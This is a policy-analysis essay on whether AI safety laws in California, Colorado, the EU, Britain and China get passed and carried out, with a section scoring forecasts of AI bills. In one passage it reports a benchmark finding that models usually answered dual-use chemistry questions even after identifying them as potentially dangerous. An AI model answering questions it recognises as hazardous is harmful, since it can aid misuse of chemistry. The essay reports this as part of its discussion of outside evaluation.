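SB 53 requires California's offices to do little beyond receiving reports and suing violators. None of them has to test a model or decide whether a safety plan is good enough. California could therefore carry out the law with a few people and its existing lawyers. But a company could publish a poor plan and follow it without ever hearing from an official who understands the plan's flaws.

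Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed the European Union's AI Office to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. CAISI has no such legal right of access. In 2025 the European Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, but that included people who fund research and promote the use of AI, so the number available to examine frontier models was much smaller.

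### Why executive action came first in North Carolina

Governments often start with whatever their existing staff can do. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) studied how North Carolina governs its own use of AI. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, some before and some after it released a roadmap in July 2026, and analysed 49 documents from 19 states.

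The first duties to take effect required agencies to list their AI systems, monitor them and set up oversight teams. The executive branch imposed these duties on its own, partly through an order the governor signed in September 2025. Two bills with enforcement provisions have sat in legislative committees since spring 2025. One would make developers report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

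Gaikwad and colleagues found several reasons for this order of events. A governor can tell agencies to make an inventory, but only the legislature can create a right to sue. A statute also has to survive legal challenges that an internal instruction seldom faces. An existing office can take on an inventory, whereas a complaints process needs new staff with the authority to correct decisions. One council member said that some commitments would demand "too much effort and human capacity" from the people who had to fulfil them.

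Council members may prefer to cite limited capacity over a less flattering explanation, and Gaikwad and colleagues accept that industry influence and symbolic politics could also have contributed. The study also concerns a state's own software rather than frontier developers. Still, its account fits federal events in 2026, when the White House set up voluntary reviews while bills with enforceable duties stalled.

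North Carolina's quick action had a drawback. Agencies must notify people whom their AI systems may affect, but the document that imposes this duty states that it creates no enforceable right, so a person who never gets the notice can't use the document to demand one. An analyst who counts such a measure as carried out should specify which part.

### Colorado's law that never started

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first broad state law on the use of AI in decisions about areas like jobs, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite "reservations", as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but after attempts to amend it failed in the regular 2025 session, legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026.

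On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the original never took effect. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments but still requires disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

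The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Musk's company xAI sued over the original act in April 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the case could delay the new law. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was already suspended.

The attorney general's capacity was probably not the reason Colorado replaced the 2024 act. Opponents complained mainly about costs to companies and said that technology firms would avoid Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The replacement also added to the attorney general's work in one respect, by making it mandatory rather than optional to write detailed rules, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* shows. Legislators would be unlikely to have added that duty if they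 had been worried that the office was overworked.

Capacity became a better explanation after the new law passed, because the attorney general had less than eight months to write the rules. His office published an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The office kept the January date but promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The shortage of time is real, but citing it also helps the Chamber argue for the lighter rules it wants.

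The 2025 postponement moved the start date past the end of the 2026 legislative session, which gave opponents another chance to change the law before any company had to obey it. A late start date should therefore lower the estimated chance that a law will be carried out, even if the agency needs the time.

### Europe's missing standards

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. They set fairly general requirements for matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. European standards bodies were supposed to turn these into technical specifications, and a company that followed the specifications could presume it had complied with the law. The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline. Many member states were also late in naming the authorities that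 would enforce the duties.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moved the start to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

The missing standards were a problem because small companies and inspectors would have had to guess what "appropriate" human oversight meant. But they can't fully explain the delay. In July 2025, when the standards had already missed their April deadline, dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, then proposed a delay four months later. The companies' campaign and a wider worry about European competitiveness probably affected the timing.

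The Commission first proposed delaying the duties until soon after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as a limit. Governments and the European Parliament preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around these more easily, but the duties will now not start any earlier, even if the standards are ready. The package also loosened some duties that did not depend on the standards, including one on training staff to understand AI.

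A useful test in both cases is whether the remedy fits the stated problem. A shortage of time or staff is a reason to move a date or provide money, but a poor reason to remove a duty that companies would have carried out themselves, as Colorado did when it dropped its requirement for impact assessments. By this test, a lack of capacity explains a good part of the European delay but little of Colorado's repeal.

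### Can outside evaluators fill the gap?

A government that can't hire enough experts can use another organisation's. In October, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for models, published a test it had developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous.

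The partnership gave CAISI a test it would have struggled to build with so few staff. Scale also kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them. But this was the first test from an agreement announced 20 months earlier. Scale is also not neutral, since it sells evaluations to companies and governments, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025.

Some proposals would delegate writing standards as well as testing. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the White House may let leading developers set up their own body to write safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have a similar body, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency with thousands of employees, approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. CAISI is far too small to oversee an AI standards body in this way.

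Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government must still analyse the results and make the decisions. Outside evaluators can reduce the number of officials needed to write and run tests, but the government still needs some officials who understand them. If a commerce secretary blocked a model because of its score on Scale's chemistry questions and the developer sued, someone from the government would have to explain to a judge why a score of 67% meant the model was too dangerous.

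## Do these judgments carry over to the European Union, Britain and China?

Any member of the US Congress can introduce a bill, and the difficulty is getting it past everyone who can stop it. In the European Union, Britain and China, the difficulty often comes earlier, because a few people decide whether there will be a serious bill.

### The European Union

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose most EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member governments vote, can amend a proposal, and both must approve the final text. The Commission can also withdraw a proposal. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI because it foresaw no agreement, and the members of Parliament who wanted the directive could not prevent the withdrawal.

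The Council decides by qualified majority, which requires votes in favour from at least 55% of the governments (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Blocking a proposal on population grounds takes at least four governments, so the three largest cannot do it alone.

That last rule mattered in late 2023. The Commission's original AI Act proposal, from April 2021, had no specific duties for general-purpose models because ChatGPT was still 19 months away. The Parliament added such duties in June 2023, and by October negotiators were close to agreeing on stricter ones for the most powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected. They instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, with no penalties at first. France and Germany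 each had a developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies had lobbied against the duties. The Parliament's officials walked out of a meeting in protest.

The three governments represented about 47% of the EU's population. The other 24 represented only 53%, well short of 65%, but they would still have won under the four-government rule. To block them, the three needed one more government of any size, even Malta's.

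They could probably have found a fourth, so a lack of votes doesn't explain why the duties survived. A better explanation is that a blocking minority could stop the whole Act but could not remove one chapter, because the Parliament also had to agree and its negotiators insisted on binding rules. If a government valued the rest of the Act at 10 and disliked the duties on models at 4, blocking the Act would have left it worse off by 6. All three had supported the Act in general, so their threat to block it was not very believable.

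Negotiators also had other things to trade. Governments wanted the police to have more freedom to use facial recognition, and they got some of it even though many members of Parliament were opposed. Time was also short because the Parliament faced elections in June 2024 and Spain, which was chairing the talks, wanted a deal before its term ended in December 2023.

The negotiators reached that deal on 8 December. It requires all developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation and summarise their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Only models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a compute threshold, need safety evaluations and incident reports. The deal also kept the codes, but as a way for companies to show that they are meeting their legal duties. President Macron was still complaining about the rules three days later, but all 27 governments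 endorsed the text in February 2024.

Asking what each government would lose if the talks failed was a better way to predict the outcome than adding up the opponents' power in November, which would have suggested that the duties would disappear. The same approach also did better in tests of bargaining models on earlier EU decisions.

The Commission still controls proposals after a law passes, so Members of Parliament who want stricter duties for frontier models can ask for an amendment but cannot introduce one. The Commission reopened the Act with the Digital Omnibus when it wanted to delay parts of it.

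### Britain's missing bill

A British government with a secure majority faces very few formal vetoes. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in 2024. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, but by convention it doesn't vote down bills that carry out the governing party's manifesto promises. Courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, traces how the promise weakened. In 2024, the King's Speech, which lists the bills a government plans for the session, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The May 2026 speech didn't mention an AI bill. Ministers had also promised a consultation on the proposals, but it never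 began, according to *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill*, an opinion article in PoliticsHome.

Lack of parliamentary time is a poor explanation, because ministers found room for the bills they wanted most. The Institute for Government (2026) counted 37 bills in the May programme, an unusually large number for a government's second session.

Two other causes are more plausible for 2025. Ministers reportedly delayed the bill to avoid a conflict with the new Trump administration. They then considered combining it with rules on copyright, which musicians and film-makers were fighting over in the House of Lords. Combining them would have given a narrow bill about a handful of developers many new opponents.

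In late 2026 the government gave a different reason for not legislating. Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that summer, had just confirmed that hackers, probably using AI, had attacked the department that pays benefits. He warned MPs that AI was at a "tipping point", Barker (2026) recounts in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. But on 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a frontier AI law and mandatory testing before release. He feared that Britain would pass a law and then have "lost access to the frontier models", according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*.

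Reynolds's argument is about implementation, since he accepted that the risks exist and could count on a majority to pass a bill. The leading developers are American and Chinese, but Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU already sets terms for AI sold there, and most of the leading American developers signed its code of practice in 2025 rather than leave. But the EU has more than six times as many people as Britain, so a company would lose much less by releasing a model late in Britain than in the EU.

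British officials have a narrower fear, that a new regulator could lead American developers to end the AI Security Institute's early access to their models. This threat is easier to believe than a threat to withdraw from Britain, because developers would lose very little by ending the institute's tests but would lose customers by withdrawing. However, avoiding legislation hasn't made that access secure. The AI minister told Parliament that the government had spent weeks working with developers and the US government to keep it (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

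At the Labour Party's autumn conference, Kanishka Narayan, the minister, had already given another reason not to introduce a bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his claim that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer told Breese that this was an overstatement. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. The claim also does not apply to models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

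Pressure for a law now comes from the government's own side. Labour MPs hold seven of the eleven seats on Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. In November its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no statutory power to examine models, no mandatory incident reports and no power to halt a release. The committee can demand a reply from ministers, but it can't make them introduce a bill. Other MPs and peers can introduce their own bills, and Hersey (2026) noted that two already in the House of Lords could form the basis of an AI law. Such bills rarely pass unless ministers give them time in the Commons, because the government controls most of the timetable.

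The government has been more willing to add AI provisions to a bill it already had. In October it proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen, with detailed regulations to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Smith is right, the government was already seeking power over foreign developers when Reynolds said no single country could pass a frontier law. The two positions are compatible, because a power to inspect companies doesn't require each new model to be tested before release. But the amendment weakens the claim that any legal step would drive developers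 away.

Burnham prefers an international agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and Britain will host the G20 summit of large economies in November 2027. Khan points out in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) that Burnham set out four principles without committing to new laws. A global code could cover the companies that Britain can't easily reach alone, but unlike an Act of Parliament, it needs the consent of the United States and China.

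An adviser may need to recommend different work for two bills that are equally likely to become law. Suppose British ministers have a 10% chance of introducing a frontier bill in the next two years, and the bill has a 95% chance of passing if they do. Its overall chance of becoming law is 9.5%, the same as for an American bill that is certain to be introduced but has a 9.5% chance of passing. In Washington, advocates should work on the senators and the president who might block the bill. In London, they should find out what would reassure Reynolds about access, because the government already has a majority and another hundred sympathetic MPs would add little.

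### Who has to agree in China

China's main lawmaking body is the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which has about 170 members and meets roughly every two months. It almost never rejects a bill, so counting votes is nearly useless for predicting whether a bill will pass. In a famous exception in 1999, an amendment to the highway law fell one vote short, but the committee passed it six months later.

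Government agencies and Communist Party leaders make the real decisions before the legislature votes. A ministry or other agency usually writes the draft. The Ministry of Justice then collects other agencies' objections, and the State Council, China's cabinet, sends the draft to the legislature. Party leaders approve the legislature's five-year plan and settle the most important disputes. For AI, the agencies include the Cyberspace Administration, which is also a Party office, and the ministries for industry, science and public security.

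Any of these agencies can slow a law down. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg showed how much Chinese policy depends on bargaining between agencies that cannot give each other orders. China's antimonopoly law took 13 years to pass, from 1994 to 2007, partly because three agencies wanted to enforce it, and all three ended up with a share of the work.

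Agencies can act much faster when they don't need a law. China's Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and issued the final version with six other agencies that July. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final rules instead required effective steps to improve its quality, and they exempted companies that don't offer their models to the public. Chatbots that could influence public opinion still need a security assessment and registration, so China has had something close to licensing since 2023, aimed mainly at the content of models' output.

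China's State Council listed a draft of a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. Its 2025 plan dropped the draft and mentioned only legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI. The government gave no detailed explanation. The most likely reasons are that leaders put economic growth and competition with the United States first, that agencies disagreed about which of them would be in charge, and that existing rules already gave the government the control it most wanted, which was over content. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. In October 2025 the legislature instead added a short article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law.

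On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. This makes a general law somewhat more likely, because the commission is responsible for economic growth and might have been among the agencies most inclined to object. But it cannot commit the Party leadership or the legislature, and more amendments to existing laws would also count as faster legislation. A draft AI law in the next annual plan would be much stronger evidence.

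### What carries over

The table shows where an analyst should look in each system.

| System | Who decides whether a serious bill starts | Who can stop it later | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The Commission | The Parliament, or enough governments in the Council | Drafts, leaked papers, each government's final vote |
| Britain | The prime minister and cabinet | Rebels in the governing party; the Lords, for about a year | The King's Speech, ministers' statements, amendments |
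| China | Party leaders and the State Council | Party leaders, or agencies that object during drafting | Legislative plans, published drafts, vote totals |

Meltsner's checklist works in all three, and so does comparing a proposal with what each actor would get if it were not adopted. Specific judgments about American politics don't carry over. Nvidia and OpenAI influence Congress partly as large American companies with money to spend on elections, but in Britain their leverage comes from being foreign suppliers that might withhold something. The finding that transparency rules pass more easily than prior approval may not apply to China, which adopted a form of prior approval for chatbots within months.

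An analyst should also be less confident where less of the bargaining is visible. Journalists obtained the French, German and Italian paper within days, because 27 governments and a parliament had copies or knew somebody who did. British cabinet discussions normally stay secret for 20 years, though ministers have to defend their position in public. In China, the bargaining between agencies is mostly visible only in the differences between drafts. An analyst who gives a British bill a 5% to 15% chance might need a range of 5% to 40% for a Chinese one.

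Tsebelis's theory explains why many veto players make policy hard to change, but it doesn't predict that a government with few of them will act. Having few veto players also makes laws easier to repeal. If Burnham's ministers changed their minds and passed a frontier law in 2027, the next government with a majority could repeal it within months. An EU law would stay in force until the Commission, the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments agreed to change it.

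## How often have feasibility judgments about AI policy been wrong?

Nobody can give an error rate, because people who call an AI bill feasible or infeasible seldom attach a probability or keep a record. The dated forecasts that exist cover only a few well-known fights. Most of those with numbers come from Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* concerned the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* covered the following year. *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026* concerned New York's bill. *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* is still open.

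Most forecasts about the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws were given in words rather than as numerical probabilities. Fortune (2025) wrote in May that it faced "long odds" in the Senate. In Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, law professor Gabriel Weil thought the Senate parliamentarian would probably rule it out of the budget bill. IAPP's *Further doubt cast over viability of proposed US state-level AI law moratorium* reported that Vice President Vance also expected it to fail.

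| Date | Event | Probability | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 29 Sept 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | 15%, the usual rate of vetoes | He vetoed it | Forum participant |
| Before 29 Sept 2024 | Same | 60% | Same | Another participant |
| 20 Sept 2024 | Same | 77% | Same | Manifold |
| 16 May 2025 | The moratorium survives the Senate | "Long odds" | The Senate removed it | Fortune |
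| Early June 2025 | The parliamentarian rules the moratorium out | "Likely" | She allowed it | Weil, in Transformer |
| June 2025 | The moratorium stays in the final bill | "I don't think" so | The Senate removed it | Vance, in IAPP |
| 8 June 2025 | California enacts an AI safety bill in 2025 | 47% | Newsom signed SB 53 | Manifold |
| Early Sept 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 by the end of the month | About 75% | He signed on 29 Sept | Dean Ball, in Transformer |
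| 2 Aug 2025 | The RAISE Act is law by 1 Jan 2026 | 63% | Hochul signed on 19 Dec | Manifold |
| 6 Dec 2025 | Same | 70% | Same | Manifold |
| 16 Dec 2025 | Same | 43% | Same | Manifold |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Congress preempts state AI laws by 3 Jan 2027 | 38% | Open | Manifold |
| 24 March 2026 | Same | 24% | Open | Manifold |

Five of the eight forecasts with known outcomes gave the actual outcome a better than even chance. This is little evidence of how often such judgments are right, because all eight concern just three decisions by two governors. A forecast that gave the actual outcome less than a 50% chance is also not necessarily a mistake, since events with a 43% chance happen quite often.

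### How much evidence would justify expecting a veto?

In the weeks before Newsom decided on SB 1047, people who followed the bill argued in an online forum about why bettors put the chance of a veto near 50%. One pointed out that vetoes happen only about 15% of the time. Others thought the chance of a veto on this bill was 60% or even 80%.

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence each side needed. It is easiest to apply with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

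new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if a veto is coming than if a signature is. For SB 1047, the odds were:

- At 15%: 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 0.18
- At 60%: 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, or 8.5 times as high
- At 77%: 0.77 / 0.23 ≈ 3.3, or about 19 times as high

So to move from a 15% chance of a veto to 60%, someone needed evidence that was 8.5 times more likely to appear if a veto was coming than if one wasn't. To reach the Manifold price, they needed evidence that was about 19 times more likely.

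Newsom's hope of becoming president, which several people in the forum mentioned, was little reason by itself to expect a veto, since he had presumably had the same hope while signing hundreds of other bills. Polls that favoured the bill were a reason to expect him to sign it.

The seven Democratic votes against SB 1047 in the Assembly were better evidence that Newsom would veto it. One participant guessed that few bills reached him with so many Democratic opponents, but said they had not checked. Counting the votes on past bills would have tested this. If 20% of vetoed bills and 5% of signed ones had that many Democratic opponents, the likelihood ratio would be 4.

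Nancy Pelosi's opposition is harder to weigh. A participant believed she had never before spoken out against a state bill by a California Democrat. If that is right, there are no earlier cases for calculating a ratio, so anyone who used her statement as evidence had to guess one.

The strongest evidence came from Newsom. On 17 September he told a technology conference that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect", especially on open-source developers. Governors rarely criticise a bill in public when they are about to sign it. To move from 50% to 77% on a veto, a trader needed to think such remarks only about 3.3 times as likely before a veto as before a signing, which is plausible.

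Multiplying the ratios for all these facts would be a mistake, because the facts may not be independent. If one lobbying campaign produced Pelosi's statement, the Democratic defections and the governor's doubts, then learning about the second and third adds much less than learning about the first. Treating the three as independent, with a ratio of 3 each, would give a combined ratio of 27, more than enough to reach 77%.

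An analyst could instead start from a better comparison class. Most of the bills a California governor receives are routine, so the 15% veto rate mainly describes bills that nobody fought over. Suppose that governors veto 35% of bills that a major industry opposes. Reaching a 60% probability of a veto then takes a likelihood ratio of only 2.8, and reaching 77% takes 6.2. But the 35% rate already accounts for the industry's opposition, so the analyst can't count that opposition again as evidence.

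The 15% veto rate also misled people about another of Wiener's bills that month, which would have required new cars to warn speeding drivers. A trader in Manifold's *Will California require cars to warn drivers for excessive speeding?* cited the same rate and thought the bill would probably become law. Newsom vetoed it the day before he vetoed SB 1047. Two vetoes don't discredit a base rate of about one in seven, but both bills were unusual in ways that people could see beforehand.

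### Scoring two forecasts

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened. The outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

For the two California decisions, this gives:

- Manifold on the SB 1047 veto: (0.77 − 1)² ≈ 0.053
- Ball on the signing of SB 53: (0.75 − 1)² ≈ 0.063
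- Average: about 0.058

A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Someone who used the 15% veto rate as their forecast for both bills would have scored 0.72 on SB 1047 and 0.02 on SB 53, an average of 0.37.

Nearly all of this seemingly decisive gap comes from Newsom's decision on one bill. Ball's score also depended on when Newsom signed it. Ball had predicted a signature by the end of September, and Newsom signed on the 29th, though he had until mid-October. If Newsom had waited until 1 October, Ball would have scored 0.56 despite understanding the politics just as well.

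Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 75% likely happen about 75% of the time. Two successes can't establish this. If a well-calibrated forecaster calls two events 75% likely, both will happen 56% of the time. For a forecaster whose 75% forecasts come true only half the time, both will happen 25% of the time. Two successes out of two are therefore only about twice as likely for the better forecaster. With 100 unrelated forecasts, it would be easy to tell the two forecasters apart.

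AI bills don't provide 100 unrelated cases. The three RAISE Act figures in the table all concern a single signature, and every forecast about the moratorium depended on the same few senators. Governor Hochul copied much of SB 53 into the RAISE Act, so even those two bills are related.

A low score can also come from easy questions. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 bills about AI in 2025 and enacted roughly a tenth of them. Someone who gave every bill a 10% chance would score about 0.09 without reading any of them. So an adviser's score is informative only when compared with the score a simple rule would get on the same bills.

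Verbal forecasts are often too vague to score. In June 2026, Transformer covered the draft that became the FRONTIER Act under the headline *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Seven weeks later, its sponsors introduced the main part as a bill, which *Congress moves at tech pace* called fast for Congress. The bill then stayed in committee through the summer. Both the pessimist and the optimist can claim to have been right, because the headline didn't define "far". A percentage on a bill's page isn't necessarily a forecast either. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows "25% progression" for the FRONTIER Act, which measures how many stages the bill has passed, not its chances of becoming law.

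### Why forecasts went wrong

The base-rate forecast of SB 1047 had a flawed comparison class. It also treated the governor's signature as just another stage that most bills get through, although he was the only remaining person who could block the bill.

Many people watching the moratorium misidentified the person who could stop it. Fortune gave it "long odds" mainly for procedural reasons. A trader in Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by July 14, 2025?* argued that the provision could pass only if the Senate in effect ended the filibuster. But the parliamentarian allowed it, and both Bloomberg Law's *Senate Keeps Ban on State AI Rules in Trump Tax Bill* (2025) and Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) described her ruling as a surprise.

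The people who had relied on her to remove the moratorium predicted the result correctly but for the wrong reason. A Brier score would not show that error, but it matters for advice, because opponents who trusted her to remove the moratorium would have had no reason to spend June calling senators.

Republican unity carried the moratorium through the House, and its supporters seem to have expected the same in the Senate. But Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee that wrote it, admitted that lawmakers "didn't socialize" it among Republicans. Before the Senate voted, IAPP's *Congressional pushback on proposed US state-level AI law moratorium increases* predicted that the unity would not last.

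Some errors came from assuming that public attention would stay the same. The clearest case is the common view in 2025 that licensing was dead. After the SB 1047 veto, a trader on Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* made a similar mistake, predicting that when the next bill came around, "the people with real power will get the veto they wanted". Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. The trader could fairly answer that SB 53 was a much weaker bill, which may have been what the powerful wanted.

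That defence points to the hardest problem with this record, which is that the bills kept changing. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* (2025) gave the Manifold price for the Act as 80% on 8 December 2025, and added that the bet would pay out even if Hochul weakened the bill substantially. Three days later, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that she had crossed out the whole text and replaced it with one nearly identical to California's law.

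The price had fallen to 43% by 16 December, and Manifold's *New York State RAISE Act becomes law?* stood at 49% on 15 December. Traders may have feared that the sponsors would reject her version or that the talks would run into January. President Trump's order against state AI laws, signed on 11 December, may also have worried them. The crowd forecast on Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's … (RAISE) Act become law* (2025), which gave the bill until 7 February, was just as unstable, once rising by nearly 28 points in a day to 58.8%.

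Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December. Anyone who had bet on the act in August won, including people who wanted the ban on risky releases that she had insisted on removing. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains that the enacted text was still the strict version because the legislature had not yet passed her revisions.

The moratorium changed so often that people who wrote forecasting questions had trouble keeping up. If the Senate had passed the compromise between Blackburn and Cruz, a five-year pause tied to broadband grants, Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) would have counted it, because its rules accepted a moratorium of any length, with or without a link to funding. Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a … AI moratorium* (2025) asked about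 a moratorium of five years or more, so it would also have counted the compromise, provided that Trump signed the bill.

The answer would have been much less clear in Manifold's market *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025). Its creator ruled in late June that a penalty of $500 million per state would be too small to count as a ban, that $40 billion might be enough, and that all bets would probably be cancelled if the outcome was ambiguous. An adviser whose client asks "Will the moratorium pass?" also has to decide what would count as a moratorium.

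### Remembering what people expected

Once people know how an event turned out, they tend to misremember how likely they thought that outcome was. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to give probabilities for possible results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their answers, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

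Surprise can distort memory in the other direction. A week after the Senate's 99–1 vote, Project Liberty's *The 99-1 vote that saved state AI laws* (2025) described the moratorium as having gone "from likely to dead" within days. That description is reasonable for the last weekend of June, when Blackburn had just agreed to a compromise, but not for the previous six weeks, when Fortune, Vance and others doubted the provision would survive. People who remember only the reversal will conclude that nobody can predict Congress, although the most common forecast was correct.

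The table has a similar bias, because people set up markets for bills that look important and uncertain, and journalists record predictions about bills that might pass. Hundreds of AI bills die in committee each year as expected, but nobody records those forecasts. The table therefore probably overstates how often an ordinary judgment of infeasibility is wrong. To keep a fair record, an adviser would have to write down a probability for every bill a client asks about, including the hopeless ones, along with the date and the version of the text.

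### A forecast to check in 2027

The federal preemption market closes on 3 January 2027, and even a law that overrode only a narrow class of state AI rules would count. Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. The earlier prices of 38% and 24% came from only six and 13 traders, respectively, so the result will be weak evidence of how well crowds forecast in general.

Hashim made a bolder forecast on 4 November 2026, the day after the midterm elections. He suspected that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act would pass "in the first few months of next year". The bill would set demanding safety standards, require developers to submit their most powerful models for testing and approval, and preempt state law more narrowly. He expected Republicans to defy Trump more readily after the midterm defeat and AI companies to soften their opposition.

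He gave no probability and did not define "passes". He discusses the president's signature separately, so he probably meant passage by both chambers. A scorable version might be: "By 30 April 2027, the House and Senate have both passed a bill that requires government approval before the release of the most powerful models and overrides fewer state laws than the FRONTIER Act." Passage by the House alone would be a much easier test, since Democrats will have a large majority there.

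The forecast assumes that Democrats will agree with one another, and a similar assumption about Republicans failed in 2025. Two days after Hashim's article, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) expected the pressure to deliver results to divide the party, because its new members had won in very different places and had little consensus. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the many competing proposals the party had already produced before the election. The same article reports that Guthrie, a Republican, supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue", which makes the forecast somewhat more plausible. But a senator could accept a kill switch and still oppose requiring approval before release.

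A useful comparison is January 2007, when Democrats had just taken both chambers of Congress under a Republican president, George W. Bush. That month the House passed the six main bills the party had promised. By the end of April both chambers had agreed on only one of them, a minimum wage increase, which they attached to a war-funding bill that Bush vetoed on 1 May. The increase became law later that month as part of a replacement funding bill.

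Democrats will have larger majorities in 2027, but they had been promising a higher minimum wage for years, while the MONITOR Act is only days old. The comparison suggests that a strong AI bill is considerably less likely to pass by April than by the end of the year. If both chambers pass one by 30 April, a forecast of 20% made now will score 0.64 and a forecast of 60% will score 0.16. If they don't, the forecasts will score 0.04 and 0.36 respectively.

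## Is feasibility a fixed limit or something advocates can change?

Advocates partly determine a bill's chances by deciding what to ask for, so they can't treat those chances as given the way a forecaster can. Some supporters of AI safety laws want to propose only what legislators might accept now, because a reputation for good sense takes years to build and is easy to lose. Others think legislators come to accept more only after somebody has asked for more. Nearly all the constraints they argue about are soft, so neither side can settle the disagreement by pointing to a fixed limit.

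### Usefulness against feasibility

People who work on AI governance often describe a tradeoff between a proposal's feasibility and its usefulness, meaning how much it would reduce risk if implemented. For example, one standard might require outside auditors to inspect an AI company every quarter and bar the company from starting a large training run without strong evidence of safety. Another might have the company design its own audits and report whatever it considers dangerous. Companies would accept the second standard much more readily, mostly for the same reasons that make it less useful.

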